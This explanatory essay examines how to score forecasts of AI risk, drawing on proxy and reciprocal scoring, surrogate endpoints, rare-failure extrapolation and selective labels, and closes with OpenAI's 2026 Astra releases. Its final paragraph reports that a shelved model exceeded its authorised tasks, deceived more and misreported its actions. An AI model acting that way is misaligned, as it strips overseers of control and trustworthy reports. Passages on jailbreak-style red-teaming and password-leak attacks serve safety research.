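A forecast of 70% has $S_1=0.09$ and $S_0=0.49$. With the monitor's error rates, $R_1=-0.024$ and $R_0=0.547$. If the safeguards failed, the monitor flags a failure 80% of the time, and the expected score is $0.8\times(-0.024)+0.2\times 0.547=0.09$. If they did not fail, the monitor flags a failure 10% of the time, and the expected score is $0.1\times(-0.024)+0.9\times 0.547=0.49$. Both match the true Brier scores. $R_1$ is slightly negative because it compensates for the weeks in which the monitor is wrong.

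The correction removes bias but adds noise. It widens the gap between the two possible scores by a factor of $1/(1-e_0-e_1)$, here about 1.4. Telling A from B would take around 1,220 questions instead of 520. When the two error rates add up to 1, the monitor's verdict is unrelated to the truth, and the formula would divide by zero.

The company also needs accurate error rates, especially for rare harms. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 11%, but the company thinks the false-alarm rate is 10%. A forecaster would then get the best expected corrected score by forecasting 2.4% instead of 1%. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter for a common event, but here it is as large as the risk itself.

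Liu and Chen then use other forecasters' reports as the noisy verdict and estimate the error rates from how often those reports agree. Two people who each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong agree 68% of the time, as do two people who each have an independent 80% chance. Agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, so the method also needs information about how common the events are overall, along with many questions and many forecasters. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores came close to participants' true average Brier scores.

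The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent given the truth. If everyone relies on the same mistaken report, they will always agree, and the method will estimate everyone's error rate as zero.

### Paying people to predict each other

In the methods so far, the organiser compares forecasts after people have made them. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) make the comparison part of the task. They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

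Karger and colleagues argue that scoring forecasters against other forecasters leads them back to the truth, though it might seem to reward guessing at other people's opinions. In their example, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they get a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and none of them would gain by departing from the shared answer. But if the other two know that one of them always does the careful work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best option is to do it too.

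Karger and colleagues list four ways this can go wrong. People may adjust their answers because they expect the other team to be biased. They may be lazy, or collude with a friend on the other team. They may also ignore something they know because the other team is unlikely to know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

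Large teams would not solve this problem for an AI company. If an employee has seen confidential test results, almost certainly no outsider has, however many there are. Reciprocal scoring would reward that employee for ignoring the results. A company should use it only among people who have seen the same information.

Karger and colleagues tested whether the method gets people to forecast well. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about COVID-19, the weather, markets and earthquakes, all resolving at the end of the month. They randomly assigned each person to one of three reward schemes, each with five prizes of $100. They also gave the same questions to 17 superforecasters. The errors below are in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

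| Group | Who won the prizes | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Brier scoring | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.87 |

People paid to predict superforecasters' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as people paid to predict the outcomes (Brier scoring), and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which also used people's estimates of how high and low each answer might be, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

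The median answers suggest why the two groups did so similarly. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group, who were paid to be accurate, came closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group, who were paid to predict it. For new COVID-19 cases in India on one day, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, compared with 118,000 in the Brier group and 122,000 in the reciprocal group. Participants in the reciprocal group probably had little idea how superforecasters would differ from them, so they gave their own best guess. Reciprocal scoring is meant to produce this behavior, but it may do so only when participants don't know how the superforecasters tend to forecast.

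The experiment also shows only that reciprocal scoring motivates people, not that the people whose forecasts come closest to the other team's are the ones to believe.

A second study applied the method to questions without a checkable answer. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American lives pandemic policies would save. Their rankings of 13 policies correlated at 0.83, although the teams had not communicated. Both teams ranked measures such as a three-week stay-at-home order highly. Later studies found only weak evidence for these measures, though Karger and colleagues note that the real orders were usually less strict than the one the teams assessed.

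The forecasters had also predicted total deaths, which could be checked against reported figures. Their median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Careful forecasters with excellent records had agreed closely about the policies but badly underestimated the size of the pandemic, and an organiser who saw only their agreement could not have detected that error.

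### When everyone makes the same mistake

The XPT offers a similar case for AI. Its superforecasters put the chance of the 2025 Olympiad gold at only 2.3%. In a hypothetical comparison, one participant said 40% and another said 3%.

| Forecast | Proxy score in 2022 | Brier score after the gold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.142 | 0.36 |
| 3% | 0.00005 | 0.94 |

The proxy score ranks the second participant far ahead of the first, but scoring against the outcome reverses the order. The adjustment that Witkowski and colleagues use to make crowd forecasts more extreme would make the problem worse, because it turns 2.3% into 0.06%. The other methods don't help either. Under surrogate scoring, the superforecasters' agreement would count as evidence that they rarely err. Reciprocal scoring would reward the first participant for abandoning her 40% forecast once she guessed the other team's likely forecast.

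Scoring against a later crowd would help only if the crowd moved far enough before the outcome. The first participant would score better than someone who repeated the original 2.3% only after the crowd passed about 21%, halfway to her forecast of 40%. If the crowd had reached only 15% by the time a company had to decide, she would still score worse, even though all the news had supported her forecast.

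One event can make almost any bold forecast look good, so this comparison uses all four of the tournament's AI questions, on which domain experts did better than superforecasters. If we treat each group's figure as one forecast and use the superforecasters as the crowd, the experts get an average proxy score of 0.026 and a typical superforecaster gets 0. Lower is better, so the proxy scores favour the superforecasters, but the later Brier scores were 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The proxy scores would have put the experts first if the organisers had used them as the crowd, because the choice of crowd largely decides which group scores better when two groups disagree.

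These methods can be reasonably defended. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that under reciprocal scoring, if every team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. Karger and colleagues add that when a panel is known to be well calibrated, assuming that the others are biased is no longer a good way to win. Nobody in 2022 could be sure that 2.3% was too low, and most people who disagree sharply with a good crowd are wrong. A participant who said 40% might have been giving high probabilities to everything.

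That reply holds when the crowd errs in different directions on different questions, so that its errors cancel out over many questions. It also requires that people forecast independently, from the same information, and that they can't foresee which way the crowd will be wrong. Geopolitical tournaments come reasonably close to these conditions. The AI questions in the XPT did not, because underestimating the pace of progress made all four forecasts wrong in the same direction. Forecasters have since read about that error, and anyone who expects the next crowd to repeat it can now improve their score by underestimating too. This weakens Witkowski and colleagues' argument that forecasters are unlikely to know a crowd's bias well enough to exploit it.

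A company can check whether these conditions hold by computing the proxy scores its forecasters would have received at the time on past questions, and testing whether those scores predicted their later Brier scores. It should do this separately for benchmark results, safeguard failures and business forecasts, and give no weight to closeness to the crowd in any category where the proxy scores were not predictive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using intersubjective measures on long-range questions, likewise as a supplement to accuracy scores.

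For rare catastrophes, there are no past outcomes to use for that check. If the company scored forecasters against a panel of tournament winners with a median of 0.2%, the weapons specialist who said 3% would do worse than the colleague who said 0.1%, but the specialist would do better if the panel were biologists with a median of 4%. The managers would learn nothing about the risk from either result that they didn't already know from the two medians.

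### Predicting other people's views on AI risk

The XPT also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of existential risk. One interpretation is that people who understand others' reasoning have better judgment generally, in which case their low estimates deserve extra weight.

The correlation could instead arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most of the group gave low estimates, participants with low estimates could predict the group well by consulting their own opinion, while those with high estimates had to imagine a view they did not hold. Low estimates would then correlate with accurate predictions of the group even if both kinds of participant had equally good judgment.

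Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of risk. This gives the first explanation no support, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. A better test would be whether people can predict the views of a group they disagree with. Karger and colleagues describe a related proposal for debates about China, which would divide opinion into four schools of thought and look for forecasters who could predict what each school would say. On AI, someone worried about catastrophe who can accurately predict the sceptics' median estimate has shown that they understand an argument they reject, and so has a sceptic who can predict the worried group's. That would be some reason to take their own estimates more seriously, though it wouldn't show that either estimate was correct.

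Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers also creates a reporting problem, because readers can easily mistake those predictions for the forecasters' own beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had to correct its report of one such question. Suppose a virologist thinks a harm has a 30% chance and expects the panel's median to be 10%. She should answer 10% when asked about the panel, but a reader who took that as her own estimate would understate her concern by a factor of three. If nearly every panellist believed 30% but expected the others to give lower numbers, the published median could be 10%. A company that uses such questions should ask for both numbers, publish them under separate labels and base its decision on the panellists' own forecasts.

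## Early indicators used in place of the final outcome

An early indicator is a measurable event or quantity that arrives sooner than the outcome of interest and is used in its place, as a benchmark score might be for later misuse. Scoring forecasters against one another is also quick, but unlike an early indicator, it adds no new facts about the model or the harm. A company can score forecasts of indicators within weeks, but those scores help it judge forecasts of harm only if the indicator is closely tied to the harm. Researchers in medicine and economics have worked out fairly exactly how close the tie must be.

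### What a substitute has to capture

Doctors testing a cancer drug want to know whether patients live longer, but they often measure tumour size because it changes sooner. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for such substitutes in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The substitute has to capture the treatment's whole relation to the true outcome. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the substitute and $Y$ the outcome, this means

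$$P(Y\mid S,W)=P(Y\mid S).$$

Once we know the size of a patient's tumour, learning whether the patient took the drug should tell us nothing more about survival.

An early indicator can improve while the final outcome gets worse, as happened with two heart drugs. Some heart-attack survivors have frequent irregular heartbeats, which doctors took as a warning of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a trial of whether suppressing the beats helps patients survive. After an average of ten months, according to the medical digest Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of irregular beats did not capture.

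*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that when a substitute meets Prentice's condition, a treatment that changes the outcome must also change the substitute, but a treatment that changes the substitute need not change the outcome. Suppose a model helps novices grow viruses only once it scores above 80% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Raising its score from 30% to 60% would not change the risk.

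A single measurement rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start with older data that contain both the short-term measurements and the final outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements:

$$\mu(s)=\text{average } Y \text{ among people with measurements } s.$$

In a new experiment, Athey and colleagues then calculate $\mu$ for each person and compare its average between the treated and untreated groups. This gives the right answer only if the measurements jointly meet Prentice's condition and predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the older data. They call the second requirement comparability.

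They tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records from one site, and longer records from three others, they came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. The index also estimated the effect on employment more precisely than waiting would have, with a standard error 35% smaller.

The method did less well as a guide to individual decisions at Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early predictions about changes to the service with results measured after two months. When the index favoured a change, the two-month result agreed 79% of the time, but the index missed about a third of the changes that the two-month result supported. Those figures are reasonable for a video service, but a company deciding whether to release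 an AI model would want to miss far fewer dangerous ones.

Athey and colleagues use advertising to show how comparability can fail. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without purchases. Benchmarks have the same weakness when a developer trains a model to do well on them. An early indicator can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both it and the final outcome, a problem discussed in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). For example, if careful companies have built the strongest models and the best safeguards, past data will link high scores with few incidents, and an analyst may expect few incidents from a strong model with poor safeguards.

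Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have matched long-term results. That can work for job training, because ninth-year outcomes eventually become available. Nobody can fit such an index for AI catastrophes, because there are no past cases to fit it to. Vaccaro and colleagues propose regressing uplift on benchmark scores, which is effectively a surrogate index, but it predicts uplift rather than harm itself.

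### From benchmark score to harm

A high benchmark score is the first of four steps to an attack. The model must also be capable in realistic use, someone who would misuse it must get access, and that person must succeed. The probability of harm by this route is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

The bioweapons specialist and the tournament winner could have reached their forecasts as follows. All the numbers are invented, including the "true" ones, which nobody would know in practice.

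| Link, assuming the earlier ones hold | Specialist | Tournament winner | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores above 80% on a virology benchmark | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| It gives novices real help in a laboratory | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who would misuse it gets access and tries | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The attack kills more than a thousand people | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| All four | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.18% |

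The specialist is exactly right about the first link but far too high on the last, while the tournament winner is too low on the first and right about the last. Suppose the model then scores 85%. This result favours the specialist by a Bayes factor of $0.9/0.5=1.8$, so a company that had trusted the two equally would now give the specialist 64% of the weight. With the first link settled, the specialist's forecast of the attack becomes 3% and the tournament winner's becomes 0.2%. The company's weighted estimate therefore rises from 1.4% to 2.0%, although the true figure is 0.2%.

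The company mistakenly treated success on one link as evidence about all of them. Part of the increase was justified because a high score does make an attack more likely, but the score had no bearing on whether an attack would succeed. With different numbers, the same mistake could make a company too relaxed. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmarks well but revenue badly, which shows that skill on an early link may not extend to later ones.

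Testing also often stops early in the chain. In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, and Vaccaro and colleagues observe that they usually stop once it does, before anyone learns whether a person could act on the output. Experiments with people get further but have to use harmless stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in only if it predicts results on similar tasks. In their main text, their example of a threshold is explaining more than 25% of the variance, but in their appendix they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. A forecaster could perfectly predict the results on a stand-in with that correlation and still know little about the task that matters.

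The company should therefore ask forecasters for a probability on each link and keep a separate record for each. In the example, the benchmark result would raise its trust in the specialist's next benchmark forecast and leave its view of the last link unchanged. (Safeguards can break the chain at the third link, so a forecast of that link has to state which safeguards it assumes.)

### When the measuring instrument changes

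Even the first link is hard to score if the benchmark changes between the forecast and the result, as when OSWorld's maintainers replaced most of its tasks partway through the AI Digest survey. Benchmarks can also have flaws from the start that show up only when models get good. If the answer key is wrong on 6% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 94%, so a forecast of "above 95%" will fail however capable models become.

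METR's time horizons have a different kind of ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, so measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the collection, any higher estimate depends on the shape of the curve that METR fits. AI 2027's pace implies a time horizon of 120 hours at the end of 2026, and a forecast that long can be properly scored only if the collection has enough tasks that take a person weeks.

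Companies can also change their own thresholds. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework voided one of the AI Digest questions. A subtler change would keep a threshold's name but raise the requirements for crossing it. Someone who judged a model correctly and forecast that it would reach "High" could then get a bad score. Question writers can prevent this by copying the threshold's wording into the question and having an outsider apply it, even if the company later changes its framework.

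Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how far measurement problems affect the public record. He had planned to forecast when AI would reach various milestones but found that the data could not support the forecasts. He audited 62 AI systems and the evidence published about them up to 12 August 2026.

Costa most wanted to estimate how the computing power used to train a model relates to the length of task it can complete, but only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. Companies had not disclosed the computing power for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR measurement. Costa argues that a line drawn through the seven points would not show whether computing power, better algorithms or changes in testing had produced the trend.

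He also checked whether results on old and new versions of a test are interchangeable. METR had measured seven of the systems on both versions of its task collection. Costa fitted

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon})=\alpha+\beta\log_2(\text{old horizon})$$

and got a slope $\beta$ of 1.21, with a 95% range from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount, which leaves the growth rate alone. At 1.21, a horizon that doubles every seven months on the old version doubles every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. Someone who had correctly extrapolated the old trend would look too cautious. The range is wide, though, and at its lower end the doubling time would still be 6.9 months.

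Whether a harder version of a benchmark widens the gaps between models can depend on the units. Six systems had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, the gaps between them were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro, but they were about the same on both tests when Costa converted the scores to log odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. He calculates that detecting a 10% distortion between versions would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

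Another weakness of the record is that METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of its 71 quantitative results. If METR's tasks suit AI systems unusually well, all 52 share that error, and others have made too few overlapping measurements to estimate its size. Forecasters who do well on time-horizon questions may do so partly because they are good at predicting results on METR's tasks.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems for his own purposes, so the proportions may not hold for all AI models. The paper also covers only public evidence. A company knows how much computing power each of its models used and can test them all on both versions of a benchmark, so its staff may be able to estimate relationships that outsiders cannot. When it puts questions to outsiders, it should specify the benchmark version, the tools the model may use and the computing power allowed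 for each attempt. It should also keep a few old models available to run on each new version of the benchmark.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

One early indicator is how often a model fails on test prompts before release. A company can test a few thousand prompts, but the public may send billions. If the model safely answers each of 1,000 test prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion requests.

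Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of the same prompts by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The chance $p$ that a given prompt does so is its elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues convert it to a risk score,

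$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

$$\ln(\text{share of prompts scoring above }\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

Among $n$ prompts from the same source, the riskiest should be roughly a one-in-$n$ prompt. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives its forecast score, $-(\ln n+b)/a$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line, because it shows that the upper ends of many distributions have this shape.

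On this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For an invented example with two points instead of the usual ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest prompt has 1%. The values of $-\ln p$ are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds.

| Riskiest prompt in | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability |
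|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

No prompt in the test came close to getting harmful answers regularly, but the company should expect 100,000 prompts to include at least one that gets a harmful answer about one time in eight. The combined risk can be high even when every prompt is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 prompts had only a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there would be a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

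Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the chance that the model would give one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation to calculate exactly.

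The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could be small in absolute terms. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

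In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a company needs to know, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a keyword that would make it useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The largest simulated deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the test, so extrapolation to billions of prompts has not been tested. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. A company could check the forecast against real use by scoring the first 100,000 prompts in a staged release. That would give the method a track record within days, but only for predicting what the model writes, and harm depends on what people do with that output.

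### When a risky kind of prompt is missing

The straight line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test. In the invented example, suppose one user prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt. The forecast for 100,000 prompts would then still be 13%, even though about 20 of them would use the trick.

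Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also found that forecasts were too low on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, the method underestimated this chance for the riskiest prompt. They point out that if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can do better.

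Schwarzer and Niekum train the model further to make it more predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. However, a model can also become predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In a run without a safeguard against this, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore normally block the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

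The method was tested in two artificial settings, built so that the test would usually lack the riskiest kind of task. In one, a language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks optimised against the model by computer search. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. In the other, a program steers an agent through a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts.

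| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast, leave the model alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Train the model to be safer | under 6 | 15 |
| Train the model to be predictable | about 60 | 14 |
| Train it to be safer, then correct the forecast | under 6 | 26 |
| Train it to be predictable, then correct the forecast | about 75 | 52 |

These are squared errors, so a factor of 60 means the typical error shrank about eightfold. On the grid, the new training was no better than ordinary safety training until a correction was added to both. In the password game, the new training also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as safety training did.

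The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have. The new prompts that Schwarzer and Niekum tested were all of kinds they had used in training, so a trick invented after release could still make the forecast wrong.

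Training on a risk score can also make the score unreliable as an indicator. The score in the password game covers only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained version in none. They recommend that anyone using the method run similar checks with measurements not used in training.

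## When the release decision changes the outcome

A company can run tests like these on a model it never releases. But what customers and attackers do with a model depends on the release decision, which often depends on the forecasts the company wants to check. If the company withholds the model, there is no outcome to score. If a warning leads the company to add safeguards, the outcome no longer shows whether the warning was right. A published forecast may also change how people outside the company behave.

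### Withheld models

Statisticians call outcomes that go missing in this way *selective labels*. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) defines the recorded outcome $Y$ as

$$Y=\begin{cases}Y^* & \text{if } D=1,\\ \text{missing} & \text{if } D=0,\end{cases}$$

where $Y^*$ is the true outcome and $D$ is 1 if the decision-maker lets the case go ahead. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of defendants who stay in jail until trial, so that nobody learns whether they would have turned up in court.

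Suppose a forecaster reviews 100 models and flags 20 as dangerous. The company withholds those 20 and releases the other 80, two of which cause harm. The company can see that the forecaster missed two dangerous models, but it can't see how many of the 20 warnings were right.

| Flagged models that would have caused harm | Share of warnings that were right | Share of dangerous models the forecaster caught |
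|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 100% | 91% |

All four rows fit the same record. A forecaster who had picked 20 models at random would also fit it if two or three of the 100 were dangerous.

Suppose the managers ignored a second forecaster, who had flagged ten of the 80 released models, including one of the two that caused harm. Anyone can count her nine false alarms. The first forecaster may have raised 20, but nobody can identify them because the managers acted on those warnings. A company that compares the two records without allowing for this will favour whichever forecaster it already listens to.

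Statistical corrections for missing outcomes rely on assumptions that release decisions tend to violate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits on how well a decision method could be doing when some outcomes are missing, much like the range in the table. A single estimate requires two assumptions: that the missing cases would have turned out like observed cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case had some chance of going ahead. The first can fail when managers withhold a model because of a worry that no test score captures. The second fails when a company with a strict threshold never releases an unprotected model above it.

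In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases in which experts decide consistently. That may be sensible for routine medical diagnoses, but a company checking whether warnings about an AI release were right would have to assume that they were whenever experts agreed on them.

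Comparing several decision-makers can also help, since a lenient judge frees some defendants whom a strict judge would have held, and their behavior can then be observed. Similarly, if one AI company withholds a model and a rival releases a similarly capable one, the rival's experience is some evidence about the withheld model. This evidence is weaker than in the court example, because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, while each AI company decides about its own models and uses its own safeguards.

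### Warnings that lead to safeguards

More often, a warning changes how a company releases a model. Suppose one forecaster gives a release a 30% chance of causing serious harm and another gives it 3%. If the company releases the model unchanged and it causes no serious harm, the outcome favours the second forecaster by a Bayes factor of $0.97/0.70\approx 1.39$. If the company first adds safeguards that cut both risks by 90%, to 3% and 0.3%, the same outcome favours the second by only $0.997/0.97\approx 1.03$.

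The difference grows quickly over several releases. After ten independent harmless releases with safeguards, the correct factor in favour of the second forecaster is about 1.3. A company that forgot the safeguards and used the original 30% and 3% would calculate 26, and would nearly dismiss the forecaster whose warnings had prompted the safeguards. A harmful release would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1 with or without the safeguards, but the safeguards make a harmful release ten times less likely.

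Forecasters may also disagree about how well the safeguards work. If the first forecaster thinks they only halve the risk, that forecast falls from 30% to 15%, and a harmless release favours the second forecaster by a factor of about 1.17. The company can't work out the revised forecast from the original 30%, so it has to ask the forecaster for it.

Some companies have rules that make this reaction automatic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, the company must have safeguards in place even during development. Under these rules, a correct warning should usually lead to a release in which little goes wrong.

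A company can recover some of the lost evidence by counting the attempts its safeguards block. If filters block hundreds of serious attempts to build a cyberattack in the first month, the warning looks justified even though no attack succeeded. The count is imperfect, since filters also block innocent requests, and attackers who expect to fail may not try. Still, forecasts of blocked attempts can be scored within weeks if someone checks a sample of the blocked requests by hand.

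### Forecasts that people react to

A forecast can also change behaviour without any decision by the company. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. If a respected panel publicly forecasts a 20% chance that attackers will use a new model against hospitals, hospitals may fix their software sooner. Attackers may also read the forecast and get the idea of targeting hospitals.

Suppose the risk would be 20% without a published forecast, and every percentage point that the panel publishes lowers it by half a point. If the panel publishes $p$, the risk becomes

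$$f(p)=0.20-0.5p.$$

A panel that publishes 20% brings the risk down to 10%, and so looks too alarmed. The only forecast that comes true is 13.3%. But that isn't the forecast with the best expected Brier score, which is

$$\bigl(p-f(p)\bigr)^2+f(p)\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr).$$

This is lowest when the panel publishes 22.5% and the true risk falls to 8.75%. The expected score is then 0.099, compared with 0.116 for the accurate forecast. Exaggeration pays because it makes the attack rarer, and rare events are easier to score well on. The Brier score is proper only if forecasters can't influence the event. (If publicity attracted more attackers than defenders, the panel could gain by playing the risk down.)

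Keeping forecasts private until the questions resolve would give the company cleaner scores, but that hardly justifies withholding a warning the hospitals could have used.

### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI's decisions about two models in 2026 show how much of a forecast can still be judged after a release decision changes the outcome. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

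"Cannot rule out" cannot be scored, since it fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 60%. But on 7 August a forecaster could have given a probability that OpenAI would confirm the Critical level by the end of September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra also found and used two unknown flaws during that test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying machine. A forecast of 80% would have a Brier score of 0.04, and a forecast of 30% would have a score of 0.49.

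OpenAI was judging its own model, but that question was about capability, which the release decision did not affect. The decision did affect the outcomes that forecasts of harm were about. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, delayed parts of the release, and trained the model to refuse more. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a release on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the most powerful cyber capabilities.

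Because OpenAI restricted Astra, nobody will learn what an unrestricted version would have done. Forecasts for the restricted version can still be scored, but even a long period without incidents would be weak evidence about whether the August warning was right. The restrictions may also have increased some risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would stop some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, so the simple assumption that safeguards cut every risk by 90% is too generous.

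In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model keeps the protections built for Astra. Releases like this add to the record of Critical models with safeguards. There is still no record of OpenAI's Critical models without them, and the company's rules are meant to prevent one.

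OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra update in September, which leaves even fewer outcomes to score forecasts against. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks, showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, and sometimes misreported what it had done. If two forecasters had given a 40% and a 2% chance that it would cost a customer money through an unauthorised action within a month of its planned October release, neither forecast could be scored, because that release didn't happen.

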